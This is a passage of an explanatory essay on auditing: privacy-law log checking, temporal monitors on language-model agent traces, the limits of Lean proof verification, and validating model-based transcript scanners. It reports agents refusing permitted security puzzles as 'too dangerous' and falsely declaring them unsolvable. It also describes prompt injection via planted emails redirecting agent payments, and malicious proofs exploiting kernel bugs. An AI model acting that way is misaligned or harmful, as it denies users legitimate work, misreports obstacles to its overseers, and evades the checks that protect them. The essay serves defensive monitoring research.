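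In the paper's example, a hospital must answer a patient's request for her records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice asks on day 3, and the checker's first run leaves the whole obligation open. On day 11, Bob, from the records department, sends her a message. After the second run, the auditor has to judge whether the message contains Alice's medical record and whether replying was infeasible on both day 3 and day 7, the two earlier times in the log since she asked. The remaining policy also allows for another reply by day 33, in case Bob's message is inadequate.

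The same algorithm can check an action before it is taken. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues suggest adding the proposed action to a copy of the log and running *reduce* on that copy. There are three possible answers: the action complies with the policy, breaks it, or complies if certain listed conditions hold. In the third case, the shop's agent could hand the refund to a person.

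### How much of a health-privacy law a program can check

Garg and colleagues applied their method to the Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They formalized the Rule's 84 clauses on sending health information to others, and the result contains 881 basic conditions. About two thirds of these (578) are subjective. For example, one clause lets a hospital tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime, but a log includes that suspicion only if someone recorded it.

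They estimate that better record-keeping, such as standard message formats, would let a program check 402 of the subjective conditions, leaving 176 subjective, or 20% of all conditions. With those changes, the algorithm could settle every condition in 17 clauses, at least 80% in another 24, at least half in another 29, and none in six.

These are counts of conditions in a legal text. A hospital may use a few clauses every day and most others almost never, so the share of real disclosures that a program could clear might be much higher or lower. A later paper, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), reports that an implementation was fast enough for practical use, but the logs were simulated.

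The conditions left for people to check also include some that employees often break. Datta and colleagues cite cases of hospital staff opening the records of celebrities, relatives and neighbours out of curiosity or for money. A log may show that a nurse opened a file but not why. Datta and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, which learns from earlier audits how many accesses of each type to inspect within a fixed budget. In *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021) try to reduce the manual work with a system that infers fragments of a formal policy from log entries. An auditor decides whether each fragment is correct, and the system uses the approved ones to handle later entries automatically. They tested the system on synthetic health records.

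### Proof trees and verified monitors

Even when the log settles a rule, a one-word verdict doesn't show the reader why. Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, built a monitor whose verdicts are proof trees. Each line of the tree follows from the lines below it, until the branches end in individual log entries. With the original, complete log, a tree for Ana's second refund might look like this:

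```
09:50  the refund rule fails for Ana
├─ refund(Ana) is true at 09:50
└─ ONCE[0,1800] check(Ana) is false at 09:50
   ├─ entries in the window: 09:30 and 09:50
   ├─ check(Ana) is false at 09:30
   └─ check(Ana) is false at 09:50
```

A compliance officer can compare each of the lowest lines with the log. The proof system behind the trees is sound and complete, meaning that every correct verdict has a tree and no wrong verdict does. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel extended the approach to rules with variables, such as the *c* in the refund rule. Their tool, WhyMon, has a graphical interface for exploring the trees and a formally verified checker that can certify them.

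A proof tree is therefore a certificate, and an auditor who distrusts the monitor can have the checker confirm the monitor's result. But the tree above is based on the assumption that the 09:30 and 09:50 entries record everything that happened in the window, and the checker would still accept it if the log had an unreported gap. Long trees may also be hard to follow, and only experiments with readers can show how many people understand the formulas in them.

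Another approach is to prove the monitor itself correct. Schneider and Traytel used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to do this for a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm, producing a monitor called VeriMon (*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, 2019). Schneider, Basin and colleagues then ran the same inputs through verified and unverified monitors to find discrepancies in their output (*A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*). Published correctness arguments can be wrong too. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* mentions that one researcher found a flaw in the correctness claim for an earlier algorithm that produced proof trees, and repaired it by restricting how the algorithm compares proofs.

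### Temporal rules on agents' traces

Researchers have begun to run these tools on recordings of language-model agents. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly and equivalent checkers on recordings from three public test collections. AgentDojo contains attacks that use a planted instruction, for example in an email, to try to take control of an agent. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one, and R-Judge contains runs that people labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration.

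| Collection | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o agent | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attack chains | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The temporal part of the rules contributed nothing to the AgentDojo results. None of the AgentDojo traces contains an approval, so a rule against risky actions without earlier approval flags every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues say that a keyword search would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because both involve moving money. At these rates, the rules could help choose runs for human review, but they would block too much legitimate work if used to stop actions automatically.

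The results improved when a rule could use the history in the trace. In one pair of runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run, but in the attack the payee's account number appears only in an email. A rule that flags transfers to payees absent from earlier account data can distinguish the two. Compared with the general money rule, it cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. The rule relies on the trace being trustworthy. Text that an attacker plants there can make a new payee look familiar unless the monitor accepts only the replies to the agent's own lookups.

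Approvals are missing partly because of how the collections work. An AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, so the user can't approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which a user talks with the agent throughout, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 traces. A temporal rule would therefore have much more to check in the logs of a company whose agent asks before acting. The three attack collections also lack real timestamps, so the 30-minute refund rule can't be tested on them. The researchers tested the study's timed rules on logs they wrote themselves, where MonPoly accepted an export of data 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. These tests show that the rules work as designed, but not how often agents break them.

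Other projects use temporal rules to score or control agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, which reach the same correct answer by different steps. *AgentLTL* scores the steps against a temporal specification, without a language model as judge, and reports which part of the procedure failed. Kamath and colleagues apply rules while the model generates output, so that it cannot produce a tool call that breaks one. They report 100% conformance with the formal rules and no harmful outcomes across several benchmarks.

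### From messages to predicates

All these verdicts depend on the step that turns a log entry into a predicate such as refund(c). In the study by Kekatos and colleagues, a program did this by searching tool names for keywords. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval and matched it in the names of unrelated Slack tools. It also classed some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

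In this study, the mapping of tools to classes affected the results far more than the choice of monitor. On STAC, four monitors, including VeriMon and one that uses a completely different method, flagged the same 347 chains. But when the researchers tried four reasonable mappings, STAC detection ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%, and false alarms on AgentDojo ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

Tool names are easy to handle because a collection has a limited number of them and a person can check the list. Free text is much harder. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm lies in what a message says or in whether the agent should have trusted it, and rules about the order of tool calls don't capture this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, which turns the messages of a conversation into true-or-false statements and applies temporal rules to them.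 If Ana writes "you checked me ten minutes ago" and such a system records this as check(Ana), the monitor will pass her refund and can produce a valid proof tree for it. Language models can turn messages into these statements, but testers then have to measure how often the models misread a message.

Garg and colleagues were more cautious. They classed "this message contains Alice's record" as subjective, because a message may be free text, and left it to the auditor. A mapping program could likewise return "unknown" for any message it can't classify reliably. The message would then appear in the remaining policy as a question for a person. This would add to the auditor's work, but she would know which verdicts depended on how someone read a message.

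## Why a checked proof does not certify its own meaning

Someone has to decide whether a line of Lean expresses the claim mathematicians care about, just as someone has to decide whether a message from Ana counts as an identity check. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much a formal proof can establish, and the argument matters more now that AI systems write proofs nobody reads.

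### What the kernel and the checks around it establish

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type "natural number". Lean's kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the theorem. If they match, and the kernel has no bug, the theorem follows from the axioms the proof uses.

The intermediate steps in a checked proof don't have to mean anything. Schiller gives a toy example of a certificate with two parts: one, labelled "geo", proves only the statement "True", and the other proves 5 = 2 + 3. The final theorem, 5 = 2 + 3, uses only the arithmetic part, so the empty part does no harm. He wrote the example to answer a critic who had found a similar empty condition inside the Riemann hypothesis proof. An empty definition in the theorem's *statement* would be much more serious, because the theorem would then be weaker than it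 seems.

An accepted proof can also mislead for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Lean's placeholder `sorry` closes any gap in a proof so that people can come back to it later. Anyone can also add an axiom that asserts the theorem, and the kernel will then accept a one-line proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore describes increasingly strict checks. It separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

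| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Build the project without errors or warnings | A gap in the theorem's own proof |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | Gaps in earlier results, and axioms that someone added |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Code that added a theorem without having it checked |
| Run Comparator | A proof of a different statement, or code that changes how Lean reads the statement |
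| Run a second kernel | A bug that only one of the kernels has |

Comparator checks that the prover has proved the requested theorem, which the axiom list can't show. The person who wants the proof writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, and the prover supplies a separate "solution" file. According to Lean's *Comparator* page, the tool builds the solution in an isolated environment and checks that the theorem and every definition its statement uses are the same in both files. It then checks the axioms and replays the proof through the kernel.

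Checking a proof with a second kernel is a sensible precaution. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program prove anything, even under Comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) release note, nanoda, an independent kernel, did not have this bug. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a stronger remedy, a checker that has been proved never to accept a false statement. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs without being told to.

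Even with all these checks, the challenge file itself may be wrong. In an example on the Comparator page, the solver has to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by defining a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and proving that the hypothesis holds if and only if `ChallengeSolution` does. The person who set the challenge expects `ChallengeSolution` to be "True" or "False", but a solver can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that the two are equivalent. Comparator will accept this, so its developers say that another verifier, possibly a person, must look at every answer of this kind.

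*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) calls the kernel a "trust boundary". Everything before it, including whether the original problem was correct, needs separate validation, and so does everything after it, such as how an evaluator calculates a score. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, similarly advises readers to run several tests before drawing conclusions from AI-generated Lean code.

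### Proofs as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that theorems become reliable through a social process. Mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use the result in their own work, which is likely to expose any serious mistake. Proofs that a program is correct are long and mechanical, so nobody scrutinizes them in this way. The three concluded that program verification could not justify the same trust.

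The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages". The later success of proof assistants is a more substantial reply. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs. This is a good answer on whether the steps of a proof are valid, since a proof assistant's kernel checks every step mechanically.

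Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, think that part of the 1979 argument survives. They hold that readers make a proof trustworthy, so an unread proof confers no belief. That seems too strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release, when nobody could have read its 17 million lines. But experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and outside programmers had contributed checkers. There was still a social process, but it dealt with the statement and the checking software instead of the argument.

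James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. A proof can relate one formal object to another, such as a program to its specification, but can't show that a formal object corresponds to something outside the formal system. Fetzer was thinking of the physical machine that runs the program. A proof that the shop's software never issues an unchecked refund, for example, assumes that the server's memory works.

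Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had attacked them for seeking an absolute guarantee of how a program behaves on real hardware, which was not their goal. They accepted that there is a gap between a proof about a program and the program's behavior on a machine, and denied only that verification researchers had overlooked it. Engineers can gather evidence about the gap by testing the machine, but those tests are not a proof.

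### Three layers and a regress

Kallel and El Louadi apply Fetzer's argument to mathematics, where the thing outside the formal system is the question as mathematicians understand it. They divide "the proof has been verified" into three layers:

- **Valid derivation:** whether every step follows from the axioms. A kernel checks this.
- **Statement fidelity:** whether the formal statement, with all its definitions, means the informal question. An expert who can read both has to judge this.
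- **Significance:** whether the result is new and matters. A research community decides this over time.

They argue that a machine can't, even in principle, take over the job of judging whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Suppose an auditor wants a program to check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The program can compare only formal objects, so someone must first write Q in a formal language, as S′. Now the auditor needs to know whether S′ expresses Q, which is the same problem again. She can write S″ and compare that too, but eventually a person has to read a formal statement and decide whether it expresses Q.

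A colleague who tried to check the badly written refund rule against a second formula would run into the same regress.

Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch to look for when making this judgement. Their examples come from Flyspeck, the project that formalised the Kepler conjecture, and from proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026.

| Kind of mismatch | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
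| Quantifier scope | "For every A there is a B" in place of "there is one B for every A" | An error term in the Kepler proof |
| Reformulated target | A more convenient claim replaces the original, and only an informal argument links the two | Flyspeck states density for a finite container instead of as a limit |
| Local definitions | The author redefines a standard notion instead of importing it | A new definition of a property of groups |
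| Restricted domain | The statement covers fewer objects than the claim | A definition that considers only spaces in the same "universe" (Lean's size level) as the group |
| Condition met by construction | The object meets the formal condition, but its relation to the intended objects is in doubt | A dispute over whether some groups have a required property |
| Encoding | A claim about computation depends on the author's own model of a computer | Newly defined Turing machines and NP |

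The Kepler conjecture is that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. In a ball of radius *r* the density can be slightly higher, so the bound has the form π/√18 + *c*/*r*. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 observation that *c* in the written result depends on the packing, whereas the intended claim has one *c* for all packings. With the weaker version, the bound for each packing still approaches 74% as the ball grows, but the result doesn't give a radius at which every packing is within, say, 1% of the limit. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

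"Condition met by construction" is the least convincing kind. Kallel and El Louadi say an auditor can't rule it out from the statement alone, because the doubt is about whether certain lemmas apply to the object in the proof. Schiller's argument supports the opposite conclusion. If the theorem claims only that an object with certain properties exists, and a sound kernel accepts the proof, then such an object exists under the formal definitions, however the proof constructs it, so the auditor should examine the definitions rather than the lemmas. The construction does matter when the informal claim is about one particular object.

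### Evidence that a statement means the right thing

The regress shows that no proof can settle fidelity completely. Kallel and El Louadi go further and say that it ends in "an unaided human judgement", but that doesn't follow, because the person judging can have a good deal of help.

**Independent formalisations.** Two people, or a person and a program, can formalise the same problem separately and try to prove the results equivalent. *Sage* (2026), a system that translates problems into Lean, includes such a test on 91 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model tried to prove Sage's version of each problem equivalent to a human reference version, and Lean accepted 70 of these proofs. For 11 other problems, the researchers could prove neither that the versions were equivalent nor that they differed, because the two versions represented the problem differently.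 For one geometry problem, for example, one version used points in a plane and the other used inequalities between side lengths.

If two writers agree, a slip by one of them is less likely, but both may have misread the same ambiguous sentence. Proving their statements equivalent also may not show that the statements mean the same thing, because any two proved theorems are equivalent. Someone who can prove that there are infinitely many primes and that 2 + 2 = 4 can also prove that each implies the other. An equivalence proof is therefore good evidence only if it turns one statement into the other without first proving both.

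Rules for logs mostly avoid this problem because they contain something that varies. If two formulas are provably equivalent for *every* log, a monitor will always give the same verdict with either. Such a proof is stronger than the comparison by Kahani and colleagues, whose versions of a privacy policy agreed on several hundred test logs.

**Known examples.** An auditor can also try a statement on cases with known answers. In words, the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, says:

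`If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not -2, -4, -6, ..., and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.`

Without the clause about −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. *The Twenty Lines*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, applies this method to the other theorems in the same release, which concern related functions. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes zeros that would otherwise make the theorem false, including a column of zeros where the real part is 0.

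This method works best when someone knows which cases are likely to cause problems. For example, Lean defines division by zero as 0, so anyone checking a formula with a denominator should try setting the denominator to 0. The method won't catch a mistake in a case that nobody thinks to try.

Other people have already tested many of the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, by using them to prove theorems. A wrong definition of "prime number" would soon make some familiar theorem impossible to prove. Lean's developers count more than 750 contributors and 270,000 theorems in the library. A definition written for a single project hasn't been tested this way, and a rarely used library definition may not have been tested much either.

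Mistakes in a shared library also spread further. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns against formalising everything as fast as possible, because poor work would probably do lasting damage.

None of these methods removes the final judgement, but they can make it much easier. A mathematician who has to compare one line of Mathlib with a famous conjecture is more likely to get it right than one who must also check 60 unfamiliar definitions. The regress doesn't prevent a language model from making a first comparison, but someone would have to measure the model's error rate against human judgements.

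### A theorem about translation

AI systems increasingly translate written mathematics into Lean. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no program can do this faithfully in every case.

Their example is a passage from an imaginary textbook. Its author numbers all polynomials of a certain kind and picks one, *p*. She defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. She then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if *n* exists. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, *r* refers to nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it.

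The theorem states that, with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can tell for every polynomial whether *n* exists. The proof encodes computer programs as polynomials. For any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for *n* exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. So the textbook's *n* exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop on a given input. Even a hypothetical device that could tell would not be enough here, because the question is whether the program stops on every input. Checking inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on with the device would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one, but the search would never end if the program always stops. The proof shows that no other way of using the device would work either. Bastounis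 and colleagues construct passages of unlimited difficulty by adding further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of *n*, which is why they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

Lean can accept a translation that doesn't match the textbook. Take the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*. For every *n* there is a solution, *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so the textbook's *n* doesn't exist. But the Lean function that finds the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem without a warning.

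This is a worst-case result about a translator that must always answer correctly. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes answers "I can't tell". A cautious translator could ask for a proof that *n* exists, or write the condition into the theorem, as in "if such an *n* exists, then …". The conditional theorem is weaker than the textbook's claim, but readers can see the condition. Ordinary papers also tend to show that an object exists before using it, and people can read textbooks without a method that settles every such case. The worst-case result is a good reason to distrust a product advertised as a perfect translator, but we can't use it to predict how often a model will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

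### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

Bastounis and colleagues also give a much simpler example that is more relevant to everyday use. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The written proof relies on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and the claim that both factors are non-negative. Both are wrong. At *x* = 0 the product is −1, but *p*(0) = 1, and *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

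They gave this proof to ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which are non-negative for *x* ≥ −1, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the formal statement is faithful, but the written argument is still wrong.

The model changed an argument that was wrong, and a faithful translation of it could not have passed Lean's kernel. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result will therefore tend to repair mistakes. In a second example, the written proof was correct and the model still replaced it with a different one. Each example is a single conversation, so they show that a model can change a proof but not how often this happens. Bastounis and colleagues also report mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

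The switch is harmless for someone who only needs the theorem. It matters to a reader who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps, because Lean did not check the written text. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

### When formalising improves understanding

Formalising a proof can give people insight as well as a correct result. The best-known example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had spent much of 2019 "obsessed with the proof" and still had small doubts about it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean, with only minor corrections, and simplified it.

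Lean helped partly because, at each point in an unfinished proof, the screen lists the facts available and what remains to be shown. A person can therefore work on one step without keeping the whole argument in mind. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

However, according to Lean's account of the project, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They learned what they did by spending months writing the formal proof, and a reader who receives a finished certificate doesn't get that experience.

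In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) formalised a lemma from a standard engineering textbook about recovering a noise signal *e* from a filtered version *v*. The textbook proof changes the order of an infinite double sum without comment, but Lean requires a justification for this step. While looking for one, they found a signal for which the lemma fails. Let *v*(*t*) = *e*(*t*) − ½*e*(*t* − 1) and *e*(*t*) = 2⁻ᵗ. Since *e*(*t* − 1) is twice *e*(*t*), *v* is always 0, and the textbook's formula recovers 0 instead of *e*.

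Such a signal is hardly realistic noise, and the lemma holds with probability one for the noise intended in the textbook. But only the precise version states that qualification. An AI assistant helped write the Lean code, so people can get this benefit without writing every line themselves. In this case, the people involved still reviewed the statements and worked out what the missing condition meant.

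Mejari and colleagues hope that readers who no longer have to check every line will spend the time judging whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. Kallel and El Louadi worry that once a machine checks the lines, nobody will notice when the statement makes no sense, which referees used to notice while working through the proof. They suggest that a journal accepting a formal proof should require an expert to certify that the statement expresses the intended question, and should record the expert's name.

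## How accurately language models read logs

An expert who certifies a Lean statement may have only one line to compare with the original question, but an auditor of AI agents may have thousands of transcripts and will usually leave most of the reading to a language model. People can measure how accurately the model reads by labelling a sample themselves and counting how often its labels differ from theirs. Measured accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to almost useless, depending largely on what the auditor asks the model to find.

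### Building a refusal scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps: define the purpose, prepare the logs, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it, and use the results. In their worked example, they ran agents ten times on each of the 40 professional-level security puzzles in Cybench, and the agents solved fewer than expected. They analyzed the logs to find out whether the cause was something other than a lack of skill.

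The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts themselves. In several, the agent had called a key step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. This gave them a question they could answer by counting: how often did agents refuse? The language-model scanner that replaced their keyword search gave each transcript one of four labels:

- **No refusal:** the agent makes a real attempt at the task.
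- **Partial refusal:** it refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress.
- **Indirect refusal:** it avoids the task without openly refusing.
- **Critical refusal:** it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

To validate the scanner, they compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 transcripts. Two numbers matter in such a comparison. Recall is the share of true cases that the scanner finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high. The scanner's F1 was 0.998 on whether the agent had refused at all, and it chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. (Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and credit Claude Sonnet 4 with these scores in the next, so it is unclear which model earned them.)

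The scanner's score of 0.998 is close to the best possible, but the question was fairly easy. Refusals are usually recognisable, and the labels came from the research team that wrote the definitions. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that abandoned a puzzle by claiming it was unsolvable. They widened "indirect refusal" to include this and ran the scanner again on the same validation set. The scanner had scored 0.998 before this change, so a high score doesn't show that the categories are right. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that weren't used to refine the definitions, because otherwise the score partly measures how well the definitions fit the transcripts used to refine them.

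### Design choices

Dubois and colleagues warn that much of their design advice comes from informal experience. Later experiments have tested some of it.

**Splitting long transcripts.** Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text, so a scanner may do better on shorter pieces. But some questions can only be answered from the whole transcript. An agent can refuse in its third message and comply in its seventh, so the refusal scanner read the full transcript. Splitting the shop's log at 09:05 would separate Ana's first refund from the identity check that justified it.

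Results are mixed on whether models read logs more accurately when given selected passages instead of the full record. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system called Sauron that looks up short passages as it needs them. Giving it the full record instead raised its F1 score by only 0.01 and tripled its cost. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, found that selection helped with a harder task, identifying which step caused a failure. On long runs, one model named the exact step in 17.9% of cases when it read everything and 21.8% when it read a selected and condensed version, which used less than half as many tokens.

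Scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. If the scanner has to quote the passage and give its message number, a reader can catch this mistake in seconds.

**Explaining before grading.** A model's explanation can influence its grade only if the model writes the explanation first; otherwise, the model can only use it to justify a grade already given. Dubois and colleagues expect this order to help less with models that already reason before they answer. Explanations can also reveal that a scanner has misunderstood its task. In the Cybench case, the scanner sometimes kept solving the puzzle instead of grading the agent, until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

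Without an **"other" category**, the model has to give an unusual transcript a label that doesn't fit. The category might have alerted auditors sooner to cases like the agents that declared their puzzles unsolvable.

Two models can apply the same instructions differently. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same rubric (a written procedure for assigning labels), the models disagreed on 10 of 50 tasks. A company that switches its scanner to a newer model therefore needs to measure accuracy again rather than reuse the old model's figure, even if the newer model is better at most things.

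### Showing the evidence behind a label

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for running scanners, described in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The institute developed it with the software group Meridian Labs. It comes with scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is in a test, and for attempts to use unavailable commands. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, a scanner can number the messages before the model reads them, and the stored result then includes the model's explanation and links to the messages it mentions. On the shop's transcripts, a result might look like this:

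```
value        true
explanation  The agent refunded Ben at [M14]. The only identity
             check of Ben comes later, at [M22].
references   M14, M22
```

A compliance officer can open those two messages in the tool's viewer and decide whether she agrees. She can also record her own label there, which adds the transcript to a validation set for the next version of the scanner.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, answers broader questions about a whole collection of runs, such as why one version of a model scores lower than another. It plans a series of searches and readings, carries them out, and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce calls the reading plan the report's audit trail, because a reader can use it to trace a claim to its source. However, each step can cite only what it received directly. If one step summarises 40 transcripts and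 passes only the summaries to the next, the next step can't cite the transcripts, and a reader who wants them has to go back through the plan.

A citation can also point to a real passage that doesn't support the claim. Sauron therefore has a separate component that fetches each cited passage and checks the claim against it. The component compares exact values mechanically, so it rejects a claim that an account lookup returned $200 if the record shows $250. For claims that need interpretation, it uses a model that is given only the claim and the passage, so that the first model's reasoning can't influence the result. When Sanayei and colleagues switched off all this checking, F1 fell by 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. An auditor with a small budget might reasonably skip the checking on a first pass and use it for the cases she intends to report.

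### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, and in 50 of them the agent did something seriously wrong. Her scanner has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless transcripts | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flags are correct, a precision of about 18%. On a labelled set with 50 serious cases and 50 harmless ones, the same scanner would produce 45 correct flags and one false one, a precision of 98%. The first figure is lower because harmless transcripts are so common there that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

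Published scores often come from balanced test sets, which have as many faulty runs as clean ones. Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs, each made up of a clean run and one into which they had inserted a fault. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. At those rates, if 50 of 10,000 transcripts had faults, only about 20% of its flags would be right.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the auditor uses the flags. Reading 244 transcripts instead of 10,000 saves her a lot of reading. But if she gave her manager the number of flags as the number of incidents, she would overstate the problem nearly fivefold. For rare events such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the scanner mainly to avoid missed cases, since people can easily rule out the false alarms.

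Missed cases are much harder to measure. Suppose the auditor reads 300 of the 9,756 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts contained a serious case, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. But 1% of 9,756 is about 98 transcripts, and if the scanner had missed that many, it would have found only 45 of 143 cases, a recall of 31%. To be equally confident that the scanner had missed at most five, she would have to read nearly 4,000 transcripts without finding a case.

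An auditor can find more true cases for the same effort by running a broader scanner first, as Dubois and colleagues suggest, than by sampling at random. To find agents that cheat by searching the web, for example, she could flag all internet use and then read those transcripts by hand. This is a good way to collect examples, but it gives her no information about cases that the broader scanner also misses.

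Accuracy can also mislead when nearly every run fails. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each of 660 customer-service runs had failed. It answered "failed" for 99% of them. Since 596 runs had failed, a program that always answered "failed" would be right 90% of the time without reading any logs. Ranking the runs by the probability the model assigned to failure separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. The researchers tried only one prompt on a fairly small model, so the result is weak evidence about stronger judges, but it shows why accuracy should be reported alongside the failure rate.

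### Finding the step that caused a failure

An auditor who knows a run failed will usually want to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts had labelled the responsible agent in each run and the "decisive" step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

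*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which a model has to find each of 841 labelled errors in 148 traces and assign it to the right category. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. By October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues had better results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading each trace in a single pass, it found and correctly classified 22% of the errors in general research tasks and 4% in software repair. When used inside Sauron, it reached 44% and 10%.

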